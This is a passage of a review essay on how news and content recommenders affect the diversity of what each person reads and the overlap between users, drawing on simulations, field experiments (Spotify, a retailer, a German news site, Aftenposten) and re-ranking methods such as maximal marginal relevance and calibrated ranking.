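The two models conflict less than they appear to. The recommender in the 2019 model has perfect data on common value, so its closest equivalent in the 2024 model is the service that shows true quality. Like the 2019 recommender, that service widened each user's range and made users more alike. The results diverge only when the 2024 service has to estimate quality from consumption, which the 2019 recommender never does.

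The models also differ in two smaller ways. Users in the 2019 model become more attached to one part of the circle as they learn, which gives the recommender some narrowing to undo, whereas users in the 2024 model don't learn about similar items in this way. The 2019 model measures likeness by Jaccard overlap, which counts shared items, while Anwar and colleagues compare average genres.

The 2024 version is the more realistic guide to what happens by default, because popularity is the signal that services actually have. A front page that relies heavily on popularity will probably bring readers together around the majority's interests, and readers with unusual interests will probably lose the most.

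### Following users over time

A recommender also learns from choices that it has already influenced. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates this feedback loop based on real Amazon purchases, and concludes that it makes each person's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on fewer products. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the extra variety.

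Four months later, the same team changed its mind about the first half of that conclusion. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* adds listening records from Last.fm and runs eight recommendation algorithms for 24 simulated months, retraining each one monthly. A setting called the adoption rate controls how often users pick from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise, they choose for themselves from a set that is 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often chosen before and 20% unfamiliar ones.

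At the end of the 24 months, users with higher adoption rates generally had more varied consumption, slightly on Amazon and clearly on Last.fm. But month by month, variety fell at every adoption rate. The groups had started at different levels of variety, so comparing them only at the end made recommendations appear to broaden people's consumption.

The team attributes the decline to the feedback loop, but that is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because variety also fell when the adoption rate was zero and nobody was using the recommender. In that case, the cause must be how the simulated users choose for themselves, and the model has them return often to old favourites. This fits the 2019 model rather well. People's choices narrow even without recommendations, and the choices of those who follow recommendations narrow too, but from a broader starting point.

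The measure of variety may also exaggerate the decline. It is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person has consumed each of their items equally often and rises as a few items make up more of the total. Someone who plays three artists equally often gets the same score as someone who plays thirty equally often. A new customer who has bought each of their items once also scores 0. If purchases accumulate from month to month, the score can rise just because people buy some of the same things again.

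The effect on overlap between users differed sharply between the two services. On Amazon, three of the eight algorithms more than doubled the average overlap as the adoption rate rose from 0% to 100%. With one of these three, purchases of coffee rose by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86% when the adoption rate went from 20% to 80%. On Last.fm, where users' histories overlapped much less to begin with, the largest increase in overlap was about 15%, and one algorithm slightly reduced it.

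The most popular music on Last.fm gained plays, but almost entirely from people who already listened to it. A music service's charts could therefore become more concentrated without its listeners having more music in common. A broadcaster that wants to know whether an item is becoming a shared experience should count the people the item reaches and ignore repeat plays.

### Letting tastes change

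In the simulations by Aridor and colleagues and by Anwar and colleagues, users' tastes never change. If people come to prefer what they see, the outcome can depend on small differences in how the recommender works. Polytechnique Insights' *Are online recommendation algorithms polarising users' views?* (2024) describes a model by the physicist Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, in which collaborative filtering gradually shifts what users prefer. One setting controls how strongly the algorithm favours items liked by similar users, and another controls how strongly it favours items that are popular overall. Depending on these settings, the population ends up in disorder, in consensus or, when both settings are high, in polarised groups. Knowing that a service uses collaborative filtering is therefore not enough to predict whether it will unite or divide its users.

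Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, add a theory of how people respond. Their users have confirmation bias, a tendency to welcome what fits their preferences and reject what doesn't. If s is how well an item matches the user's taste, from −1 to 1, and b is the strength of the bias, then, leaving out a separate tendency to be generous with praise,

*chance of a positive reaction = (1 + s)^b ÷ ((1 + s)^b + (1 − s)^b)*

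For an item that matches fairly well (s = 0.5), the chance is 75% when b is 1 and over 99% when b is 5. A positive reaction moves the user's taste towards the item's category, and a negative one moves it away.

To prove that users converge, Tang and colleagues simplify this to an equation in which a user's taste for each category grows by a fixed proportion every round:

*new taste = old taste × (1 + r × the category's share of all items)*

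Here r combines the strength of the bias with the speed at which tastes change. If r is 0.1 and a site's articles are 60% sport and 40% politics, taste for sport grows by 6% a round and taste for politics by 4%. A reader who starts out liking politics twice as much as sport will, after 100 rounds, like sport more than three times as much as politics. Readers who start with some liking for sport therefore become more alike, because they all drift towards the site's most common topic. A reader who starts with a mild dislike of sport goes the other way, because the dislike also grows by 6% a round.

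Tang and colleagues' proof that two users converge assumes that both lean strongly enough the same way on one category, so they overstate their result when they call the convergence of users and the loss of recommendation diversity inevitable. Their simplified equation also has no term for how strongly the recommender personalises, so the same convergence would happen if the site recommended articles at random. The users' bias and the mix of articles on offer drive the convergence. For an editor, the balance of what the newsroom publishes therefore matters at least as much as the ranking.

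Tang and colleagues simulate the full model with data from the product review sites Ciao and Epinions and with synthetic data. The recommended lists covered fewer categories over time. Users grew more similar to the users most like them while the population as a whole became more polarised, so users were forming clusters. Stronger personalisation made the clustering worse up to a point, beyond which it scattered users so widely that the clusters loosened slightly. They do not report the average distance between all users, so it is unclear whether between-user diversity rose or fell overall. On a news site with this pattern, readers would have much in common with their own camp and little with other camps.

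### Recommenders that generate their suggestions

Some large services now use generative recommenders, which work somewhat like language models. They represent each item as a short sequence of codes, from broad to fine, and recommend an item by generating its codes one after another, whereas conventional recommenders score each item in the catalogue separately. Neither of the older models covers this method.

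*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* compares two recommenders of each kind on Amazon data, with about 4,900 simulated shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys and games. A language model plays each shopper, using a profile drawn from a real person's purchase history. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper must pick one of five products shown, and the researchers then retrain the recommender on everyone's choices. The profiles are rewritten every five rounds so that the shoppers' tastes can develop.

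The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between shoppers' lists after the last round.

| Recommender | Kind | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

If every pair of shoppers overlapped equally, 0.223 would mean that each pair shared about 1.8 of their five office products, and 0.064 would mean about 0.6. The generative recommenders kept shoppers more distinct in that category, but for toys and games one of them, OneRec, ended with the highest overlap of the four recommenders, after a peak of 0.103 in the fourth round. Three of the four results for generative recommenders therefore support the paper's conclusion that they are generally less prone to making users alike.

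In most cases, the variety of categories on each shopper's list also fell, usually more slowly with the generative recommenders. For office products, the variety of TIGER's broadest codes fell by 54%, but that of its finest codes fell by only 13%. The ten most common opening codes rose from 27% of recommendations in the first round to 87% in the last. A news page that narrowed in the same way would keep offering fresh articles while dropping whole subjects, which an editor could easily miss by counting articles.

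With all four recommenders, exposure became more concentrated on a small number of products, and a new way of generating recommendations did not remove the popularity loop.

The researchers treat low overlap as the better outcome. That makes sense for a shop, whose customers gain little from seeing the same products. A public broadcaster that wants its audience to hear about the same events might prefer SASRec because of its higher overlap in the office products column.

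These figures can't show how much of the change the recommenders caused, because every simulated shopper had to choose from a recommended list and no comparison group shopped without one. The researchers also ran each configuration only once and did not compare the simulated shoppers' behaviour with real shoppers'. The differences between recommenders are more informative than the overlap figures themselves, but some of them might also change in another run.

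### What the simulations leave out

None of these simulations models the people who make the items. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work and point out that creators may move to platforms that suit their genre. If writers on a news site see that niche articles attract few readers, they may stop writing them, and the popularity loop will then narrow the supply of articles as well as the ranking. But if they leave for a specialist newsletter, niche readers may follow them and find more of what they want than before.

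The simulated platforms also have no interests of their own and no competitors. The recommender in the 2019 model gives users honest information to help them choose, and the services in the 2024 model show true numbers. A real company that earns money from advertising may recommend items that hold people's attention over items they would value more. Users of a real service can also get news elsewhere, which simulations of a single platform cannot capture.

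The assumption that tastes are fixed is a limitation mainly of the two older models. If niche readers come to like the mainstream articles that a service pushes on them, their loss of utility shrinks over time, so the 2024 model overstates it. It is debatable whether that would be a better outcome, since the service would have removed the mismatch by changing readers' tastes.

An article in the 2024 model stays available for up to 100 rounds to anyone who hasn't consumed it, so an early lead has a long time to grow. A real news article's lead has less time, because most news is stale within days and a newspaper such as Aftenposten gives weight to recency. The feedback loop could still favour whole subjects, if yesterday's clicks on football lead to more recommendations of today's football articles. The newer simulations use shopping and music-listening records, and none of the models groups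 items into stories, so the results can't show whether readers follow the same events.

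## What happened on real services

Simulated users behave as the researcher assumes, so simulation results need to be checked against real users. In a field experiment, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of its service, then compares what each group plays, buys or reads. The published results are mixed. Personalised recommendations made podcast listeners on Spotify less alike, whereas recommendations on a shopping site concentrated sales on fewer kinds of product.

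The experiments below ran between 2013 and early 2024. The services have probably changed their recommenders since, so the sizes of the effects may no longer hold. The directions of the effects are a better guide to what a service can expect today, if the reader knows what each company was comparing.

### Opposite results from podcasts and shopping

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment that Spotify ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. Each user's home screen had a row of ten podcasts near the top, labelled "Podcasts to Try". In the control group, the row held the podcasts most popular with people of the user's gender, age group and country. In the treatment group, a neural network picked ten podcasts for each user, mainly from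 their music listening history. The row disappeared once a user had streamed or followed a podcast, so the experiment was largely about people's first choices.

Users with the personalised row streamed 28.90% more podcasts on average. Among people who streamed at least one, each listener's range of categories was narrower, with entropy 11.51% lower. Diversity across users, which Holtz and colleagues measured by comparing each listener's mix of categories with the average mix, rose by 5.96%. The narrower individual ranges and the greater differences between users both strengthen the filter bubble effect.

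Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for individual listeners is not a clean causal estimate. Random assignment made the two whole groups comparable, but the personalised row led 36% more people to try a podcast, so the listeners in each group may have been different kinds of people. People who try a podcast only when it closely matches their tastes may already have narrow interests. Including the non-listeners doesn't solve this, because they all have an entropy of 0. With them included, the personalised group's entropy was 21.16% higher because more of its members listened to something.

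Holtz and colleagues tried to address this by using age, gender and account age to estimate which users would have listened with either row. They found that entropy fell by about as much for those users as in the original result. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that these three characteristics capture every relevant difference between those users and people who needed a personal suggestion to listen.

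The diversity scores also depend on how podcasters tag their own shows, because Holtz and colleagues split each stream evenly among a show's tags. A person who plays one episode of "World's Best Parents", which has four tags, gets an entropy of 1.39. Someone who divides their time equally between a true-crime show and a sports show, with one tag each, gets 0.69. The new listeners attracted by the personalised row streamed about 1.5 podcasts each, so tagging heavily affected their scores. Listeners' ranges probably did narrow, but 11.51% is an unreliable estimate of how much.

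The figure for diversity across users also covers listeners only, so part of the rise may come from newcomers with unusual tastes. It is easier to believe, though, because the rise appeared where one would expect. Diversity rose by 14% for streams that began on the home screen and did not change significantly for streams that began elsewhere in the app.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found roughly the reverse on the Canadian website of a large retailer. Their two-week experiment in August 2013 covered 1.1 million visitors. About three-quarters of them saw no recommendations. The rest saw a panel on each product page, based either on what other people had viewed or on what they had bought. Both panels used collaborative filtering and concentrated sales. With the panel based on purchases, the best-selling product category made up 5.6% of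 purchases, compared with 2.2% without recommendations, and the top five categories made up 14.5% instead of 10.0%. Less popular products also sold more, but their sales grew more slowly than those of popular ones, so their share fell.

Individual shoppers' purchases did not become clearly more or less varied. Most buyers bought only one item in the fortnight, and variety can't be measured from a single purchase. Shoppers did show signs of exploring more widely, though. Lee and Hosanagar linked two categories whenever somebody bought from both. With the panel based on purchases, the five best-connected categories were each linked to about 52 others on average, up from 36. Shoppers bought across categories more often, but many of them bought from the same categories.

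Total sales can spread more widely even as shoppers' purchases overlap more. Lee and Hosanagar cite a 2014 study in which content-based recommendations had both effects. But when each person buys one item, concentration and overlap are closely related. With the shares above, the chance that two random purchases both come from the best-selling category rises from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 320. The shoppers became more alike, though two of them would still rarely have bought the same kind of thing.

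### Narrower reading on a news site

Neither experiment involved news. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) studied a German news site with over 20 million monthly visitors. Editors ordered the articles on its homepage, but from December 2017 to May 2018, an algorithm filled the fourth slot on randomly selected visits. It picked one of the roughly 80 articles already on the homepage, choosing from the category the reader seemed most likely to click on, based on their own past clicks and current trends among all readers. The same person sometimes saw the editors' choice and sometimes the algorithm's, so the researchers could compare how each reader responded to both.

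Clicks on the fourth slot rose by about 4% when an algorithm filled it instead of an editor. The gain depended on how much data the site had about the reader. The editor's choice did better for readers with up to three earlier visits, but for those with about 50, the algorithm's choice drew 18.5% more clicks.

Claussen and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which runs up to 10,000, to measure how narrow people's reading was. The average was about 7,500, the score of someone who gives 85% of their clicks to one category and 15% to another. Part of that narrowness probably comes from the small-sample problem that Park described. When the algorithm filled the slot, the index for clicks there was 6% higher. From the average, that is like moving from an 85–15 split to an 88–12 one.

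This is a modest change, and the slot attracted only about 3% of the site's clicks. But the change grew as people returned to the site, and it was larger for those whose reading had been narrow before the experiment. When the algorithm had little personal data and relied on what other readers were clicking, reading hardly narrowed.

The experiment also suggests that an algorithm learning from past clicks can miss a story many readers suddenly want, which is the kind of story a shared minimum is meant to protect. On days with surprising developments in Germany's coalition talks, readers clicked on fewer political articles in the fourth slot when the algorithm filled it than when the editor did. The same happened with sports articles when German athletes unexpectedly won Olympic gold medals.

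*Do not blame it on the algorithm* (Möller, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) seems to contradict the finding that personalisation narrows reading. Using data from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, the researchers simulated which three articles different methods would recommend beside each of 1,000 articles from September 2016. Two of the methods also used the reading histories of 500 people. The table gives the average distance in topic between the open article and the recommended ones, so a higher number means the recommendations are less closely related to the article.

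| How the three articles were chosen | Average topic distance |
|---|---:|
| What other readers of the same article read | 90 |
| Editors' choice | 91 |
| Similar content to the open article | 94 |
| Overall popularity | 96 |
| Similar content to the user's past reading | 96 |
| Random choice | 115 |
| What users with similar histories read | 116 |

None of the algorithms scored noticeably worse than the editors on diversity, and collaborative filtering based on whole reading histories scored as well as random choice. However, the score measured distance from the open article, which is a poor guide to how broadly someone reads. Suppose someone who reads mostly about football opens an article about pensions and gets three recommendations about football. Those recommendations score as diverse because football is far from pensions. The popularity method also scored higher than the editors, although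 it recommended the same articles to everyone.

Möller and colleagues therefore give good evidence that an algorithm need not recommend more of whatever the reader is viewing. They can't show what happens to readers over time, since nobody saw or clicked on the simulated recommendations. They warn that less common topics were under-represented, and that the share of these topics would shrink further if the system learned from its own users' choices.

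### A newspaper that personalised a fifth of the ranking

Aftenposten's test is the most useful for an ordinary newspaper, because it changed a whole front page while leaving editors in charge of the top. Both groups saw the same articles in the positions that editors fill by hand, including the first four. On the rest of the page, the personal score had its 20% weight for one group and none for the other. The test ran on mobile phones for 34 days, from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, with about 58,000 subscribers. Holzleitner and colleagues excluded the articles placed by editors from their analysis, so the results below describe only the part of the page that the algorithm ranked.

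| | Same order for everyone | 20% personalised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of displayed articles that readers clicked on | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Article displays per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Inequality between sections in displays (Gini) | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Inequality between sections in clicks (Gini) | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Different articles displayed per day | 142 | 245 |
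| Displays per article per day | 142 | 72 |
| Share of a reader's clicks on the most popular fifth of articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

The click rate rose by almost 15%, mainly because readers scrolled less. They saw about 12% fewer articles and clicked on about 1% more. Holzleitner and colleagues treat this as a benefit, since people found something to read with less effort. It is a drawback for an editor who wants readers to see headlines outside their usual interests, because readers who stop scrolling sooner see fewer of them.

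Both displays and clicks were spread slightly more evenly over the newspaper's sections. This result describes each group as a whole and doesn't show that any one person read more widely. If football fans saw more football and opera lovers saw more opera, the total could become more even while each reader's page became narrower.

The order of the ten most displayed sections changed too. Local news from Oslo fell from third place to eighth, and politics dropped from ninth place off the list. The magazine section rose from fifth to third, and football entered at tenth. These ranks don't show how much each section was displayed, and the Norway and World sections presumably carry political news as well. Still, an editor with civic aims would want to investigate a change that made the mix more even but moved local news and politics down.

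Holzleitner and colleagues count the fall in popularity as a gain because it may help prevent feedback loops. It can also mean that readers have fewer stories in common. They write that editorial rules help preserve "a shared reality", but the main text of their paper reports no measure of overlap between readers, such as Jaccard overlap or Fragmentation, that could confirm this.

The fall of about half in displays per article does not necessarily mean that readers lost a common agenda, because it can happen with almost no loss of overlap between the articles they see. Suppose 100 readers each see the same ten articles, so each article has 100 viewers. The newspaper then replaces the tenth article on each page with one that nobody else sees. The 1,000 displays are now spread over 109 articles, so the average article has about nine viewers, but any two readers still have nine of their ten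 articles in common.

Aftenposten's readers were probably closer to this example than to a real split, since 84% of their clicks still went to the most popular fifth of articles. Overlap in the algorithm's part of the page very likely fell, though by much less than half. The newspaper could check this in its logs by counting the stories that both readers in each pair had seen, including those that editors placed. After the test, it put the personalised ranking into regular use.

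### Why the results differ

The table below sets the four field experiments side by side. A dash means that the researchers' main results don't include the measure.

| Experiment | What personalisation was compared with | What the recommendations relied on | Each person's range | Across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, 2013 | No recommendations | Other shoppers' views or purchases, plus the user's own | No clear change | Sales more concentrated |
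| German news site, 2017–18 | An editor's choice | The reader's own clicks and current trends | Narrower | – |
| Spotify, 2019 | A list of popular podcasts | The user's own music history | Narrower, among listeners | Listeners less alike |
| Aftenposten, 2023–24 | A ranking led by popularity | Similar readers' clicks, at 20% weight | – | Reading less concentrated |

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because the two studies measured different things. Lee and Hosanagar looked at how sales were distributed over products, while the main Spotify results concern the categories people listened to. But Holtz and colleagues also calculated the retail study's kind of measure, a Gini coefficient, for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts. It fell from 0.692 to 0.642 with personalisation, whereas the retailer's rose. The results still differ when the measure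 is the same, so the choice of measure can't be the main reason.

The type of content doesn't explain much either. The retailer sold films, music and books as well as toys and groceries, and in every department sales became more concentrated at the level of individual products. If recommenders spread people across more products when the goods are cultural, sales of films, music and books should have become less concentrated.

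The type of algorithm does not explain why the retailer and Aftenposten had different results. Both used collaborative filtering, but purchases at the retailer became more concentrated, while reading at Aftenposten became less so. The two services differed in how users found items without personalised recommendations. The retailer added its panel to a site where shoppers had been finding products for themselves. Aftenposten's personal score took weight away from a ranking that had given everyone the same order. Spotify's personalised row also replaced a popularity list, and listening became less concentrated there too.

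The baseline therefore best explains whether people became more or less alike. Recommendations tend to make people more alike than if they chose alone, but less alike than if they all got the same list. This fits the 2019 simulation by Aridor and colleagues, in which users with recommendations overlapped more than users without them. The evidence is thin, since these experiments differ in many other ways. A service could test the explanation by randomly giving users no recommendations, a popularity list or a personalised list. Lee and Hosanagar considered comparing their panels with a list of popular items, but decided this would be irrelevant on most product pages.

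The baseline is less helpful for explaining the range of news each person reads. The information behind the recommendations seems to matter more. On the German news site, the alternative was always the editor's choice, yet reading narrowed only as the algorithm gathered personal data. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a related case in their review of earlier tests. Google News's 2007 system relied on collaborative filtering and often recommended entertainment news to people who had never read any. In 2010, Google's engineers added a method based on each reader's own interests and current trends, which the German site later adopted. This method avoids recommending entertainment news to people who don't want it, but it also removes one way they come across unfamiliar subjects.

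The results of all four experiments may also differ from what happens when a service gives recommendations to everyone for years. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, point out that recommendations can affect a control group through the choices of the people who receive them. For example, if Aftenposten's popularity score counted clicks from both groups, clicks from readers with personalised pages helped rank the control group's page, which would make the two groups look more similar than they should. At the retailer, most of the data for the recommendations came from people who saw none, so any feedback loop was weaker than it would be after a full launch.

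Spotify's experiment doesn't show whether a short period of personalisation leaves a lasting habit. The effects faded within weeks of the experiment's end, but Spotify first removed the row and then, in late May, gave the personalised version to everybody, including the former control group. After that, both groups had the same recommendations, so comparing them could no longer show a lasting effect.

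### When an AI assistant delivers the news

People who get news from an AI assistant may not share a front page. Two users can receive different answers because the assistant has different information about them, because they worded their questions differently, or by chance. Recent studies have begun to test these assistants as news sources, though often for accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a two-week automated test, run daily. The test turned articles from six regional BBC services into factual questions and put these to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with web search on.

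Users could all receive correct answers and still hear about different events, so accuracy doesn't show whether they get the same news. Factual questions also can't show which events an assistant would select on its own, because each question already specifies the event.

In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), one news practitioner describes asking an AI assistant differently framed questions and getting opposing answers, each supported by sources from the same outlet. Two readers with opposite assumptions could therefore get opposite accounts even if the assistant knew nothing about either of them. The paper also warns that when generative AI adapts a story for different audiences, the versions may keep the main idea but differ in essential information. These accounts show that such differences can occur, but they don't establish how often.

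The usual measures can also miss differences between versions of the same story. Suppose two readers get different versions of one outlet's story about a new tax, one giving the date it starts and the other giving the rate. Fragmentation would show full overlap between the readers, because both versions belong to the same story chain, and so would a comparison of outlets. An auditor would have to compare the facts in each version to notice that each reader was missing one.

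An auditor could test whether an assistant gives different users different news by setting up accounts with different histories and using each one to ask an open question, such as what the main news is today. The auditor should repeat the question several times from each account, in several wordings. If two runs from the same account share 60% of their stories and runs from two different accounts share 55%, most of the difference between users is chance. If runs from different accounts share only 20%, personalisation is probably responsible, and the auditor can then check whether some users missed stories that everybody needed to hear about.

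## Changing the ranking to reach the target

If a publisher finds from its logs that readers see too few stories in common, or that each reader's page is too narrow, it can usually correct this without replacing its recommender. Most services gather candidate items, rank them for the user, and then re-order the result before showing it. Bengani and colleagues point out that re-ordering can't help if the candidates are too alike. If the candidates are varied, the publisher can choose from several methods, but a method that makes each reader's page more varied may not give readers more stories in common.

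### Reserving places for everyone

The most direct way to bring feeds together is to put the same items in some places on every page. Suppose each page has n places, k of them hold the same items for everybody, and the rest never coincide. Two readers then have k items in common. Together they see 2n − k different items, because adding up the two pages counts the shared ones twice. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore:

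*overlap = k ÷ (2n − k)*

With four common places out of ten, the overlap is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, and with six it is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. An overlap of 0.5 would take two-thirds of the page, so an editor who aims for a high overlap score gives up most of the room for readers' own interests. Three shared events on a page of 20 items give an overlap of only 0.08, but any two readers still have three stories to discuss. Real overlap will be higher than the formula gives, because popular articles also appear in many readers' personal places.

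Common places lower between-user diversity, but their effect on within-user diversity depends on what editors put in them. Three articles about one war make most pages narrower, while articles about a war, a budget and a theatre opening would widen the page of someone who reads only about football.

Giving places to common items reduces relevance less than the share of places suggests, because the recommender drops only each reader's weakest matches. However, common items usually go at the top, where they push the best matches further down. A publisher can also reserve a place for a story and let the recommender choose which article about it each reader sees, in line with the participatory model of Vrijenhoek and colleagues. Fragmentation is the measure to use when readers share a story but not necessarily the same article.

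Researchers have published little on how to combine positions that show every reader the same story with personalised ones. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe building POPROX, a daily newsletter of Associated Press articles that has been live since January 2025 and lets other researchers run experiments on it. They found few methods for placing a "Top News" section above a "For You" section, although many news products do this. The Associated Press feed listed the top ten stories on each topic but not the top stories overall, so the newsletter used a single personalised list. The lack of an overall list isn't a problem for a newspaper whose editors already choose the stories for several positions, as Aftenposten's do.

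### Making one list more varied

Maximal marginal relevance is a common method for widening a single reader's list. The software fills the list one place at a time, and at each step it picks the remaining item with the highest score:

*score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to any item already chosen*

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, only relevance counts, and at 0, only difference from the items already chosen.

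Suppose a reader has just finished an article about a carbon tax, and the recommender has ranked a column supporting the tax first. Three candidates remain for second place.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the first column | Score, λ = 0.9 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Another column for the tax | 0.85 | 0.9 | **0.68** | −0.03 | −0.38 |
| A column against the tax | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.60 | **0.20** | 0.00 |
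| A soup recipe | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.27 | 0.15 | **0.09** |

With λ at 0.9, second place goes to another column on the same side. At 0.5 it goes to the opposing column, and at 0.3 to the soup recipe. Even at 0.5, the recipe takes third place, because it resembles neither column already chosen and scores 0.15, while the other supporting column scores −0.03. The pool has only one opposing column, so no useful variety is left after the first two places. An editor can prevent this by excluding candidates below a minimum relevance, such as 0.5, before re-ranking.

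Maximal marginal relevance re-ranks each reader's list separately, so it has no dependable effect on how much readers' lists overlap. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an open toolkit that can apply several re-ranking methods to the same recommender and compare the results. One test used data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet and lists of 20 articles. It measured how unevenly each list covered five groups of articles: those mentioning governing parties, opposition parties, both, other parties or none. With one standard recommender, maximal marginal relevance cut the Gini coefficient for this unevenness from 0.874 to 0.270. Fragmentation between readers' lists, in a version that ignores rank, barely changed, from 0.610 to 0.613. On American news data, the same combination raised fragmentation from 0.503 to 0.594.

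### What viewpoint re-ranking has achieved

To use this method for viewpoints, software has to measure how much two articles differ in outlook. Tintarev, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Same, Same, but Different* using features such as emotional tone and how confident the author sounded. They asked 15 people which of two further articles on a topic they would rather read, and ten chose the one picked for relevance alone. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result raised the worry that readers would reject diversified lists.

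Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021) report more encouraging results from a larger test in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*. They compared 214 Dutch opinion pieces on four topics by the problem each describes, its causes, the judgement of those causes, and the proposed remedy. Their software looked for the problem in the title and opening paragraphs, the causes and judgement in the body, and the remedy at the end. Moving λ from 1 to 0 raised the average diversity score from 0.55 to 0.79 and cut relevance from 0.58 to 0.27.

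The rise in diversity is less impressive than it looks because the score measured differences in newspaper section and automatically detected topics. A list could therefore score well by including off-topic articles, and the fall in relevance suggests that some lists did. Mulder and colleagues also acknowledge that the re-ranking and the score used the same topic model, which may have inflated the result.

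They then ran a two-week live test on the Dutch news service Blendle with 2,076 people who often clicked on recommendations. Below each of 24 articles, one group saw three pieces chosen for relevance and the other saw three chosen for maximum diversity. The relevance group clicked 0.31 times per set and the diversity group 0.25 times, about a fifth less. People who opened a diversified recommendation were about as likely to finish it as those who opened one chosen for relevance. Mulder and colleagues call reading behaviour largely comparable, which plays down the lost clicks. But even the most extreme setting did not drive readers away, and a milder one would probably lose fewer clicks. Eighteen of the 24 articles were about the coronavirus, so readers might respond differently to other subjects.

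*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* tests a simpler formula. Software gives each article one of 15 frames, such as "economic" or "morality", and ranks it by:

*score = similarity to the user's past reading + frame weight × similarity to the frames the user has read*

A negative frame weight favours articles with unfamiliar frames. The table shows results for Brazilian and Danish news data. Accuracy is the percentage chance that the recommender scores an article the user clicked above one the user didn't, so guessing would give 50. The other columns show how much the frames on the list differ from those in the user's history.

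| Frame weight | Accuracy, Brazil | Departure from past frames, Brazil | Accuracy, Denmark | Departure from past frames, Denmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| −0.4 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| −1 | 66.8 | 78.5 | 56.3 | 65.5 |

The milder setting gave the better trade-off on both sites. In the Brazilian data, a weight of −0.4 achieved about 70% of the possible change in frames with about a quarter of the loss in accuracy. In the Danish data, going from −0.4 to −1 reduced accuracy by another 3.3 points and made the frames less novel. The Danish readers already encountered nearly 12 frames on average, compared with about four for the Brazilians, so they had less to gain.

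These accuracy figures may overstate the loss from changing the ranking, because they are based on past clicks, and people could click only on what the site had shown them. In Mulder and colleagues' study, relevance fell by more than half, but live clicks fell by only a fifth.

### Matching a chosen mix

Maximal marginal relevance makes a list varied without aiming at any particular mixture. Calibrated re-ranking starts from a target, such as half politics and half sport, and scores a whole list by how closely it matches:

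*score = (1 − w) × total relevance − w × mismatch*

*mismatch = sum over topics of target share × log (target share ÷ actual share)*

The weight w sets how much the mismatch between the list and the target matters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this mismatch and is 0 when the list matches the target exactly. If the target is an even split, a list of eight sports articles and two political ones has a mismatch of 0.223, using natural logarithms. Swapping one sports article for a political one lowers it to 0.087, a second swap lowers it to 0.020, and a third removes it. Because the first swap removes most of the mismatch and the last removes little, a ranking with a moderate weight will usually stop short of the exact target if the last swap would lose a very relevant article. Software also has to add a small amount to each topic's actual share, because a target topic with no articles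 in the list would make the mismatch infinite.

The effect on users depends on whose mix of topics the publisher uses as the target. If the target is each user's own past mix, a football fan with some interest in politics keeps getting both, and users stay as different as they were. The POPROX newsletter asks subscribers to rate their interest in 14 topics, and Higley and colleagues suggest that such ratings could be used to set the target instead of past reading. If everybody gets the same target, their mixes become more alike.

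However, users can get the same mix of articles and still see different stories. Heitz and colleagues set the same target for all users, a list of 20 with three articles from each of the four groups that mention parties and eight articles that mention none. Calibrated re-ranking reached this target exactly on the Danish data. With the recommender described above, Fragmentation stayed at 0.612, because two users can each get three articles about the opposition that cover different events.

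Two other methods in the toolkit did better on the Danish data. One gives all users articles on a shared set of key issues and had a Fragmentation of 0.418. The other follows chains of links between readers and the articles they clicked on, then selects articles to fit the target, and had a Fragmentation of 0.394. But on the American data, the shared-issue method had a Fragmentation of 0.560, worse than two of the three standard recommenders. The link-based method kept its low Fragmentation there, but its accuracy was 51%, barely better than guessing, compared with 59% to 63% for the standard recommenders.

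When the pool of candidate articles is too narrow, the publisher has to widen it before ranking. *Democratizing News Recommenders* describes software that adds perspectives while gathering candidates. In its most aggressive setting, meant for the critical model of democracy, neutral political articles made up 52% of the results and left-leaning ones 5%. The setting brought in political news, but it only weakly reflects the critical model, which is supposed to promote marginalised and emotional voices.

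### Popular within a genre, or far from the mainstream

Anwar and colleagues designed two methods to move both kinds of diversity at once. Their "binned" method divides items into genres and measures how popular each item is for its genre:

*binned score = (item's number of readers − genre's average) ÷ genre's standard deviation*

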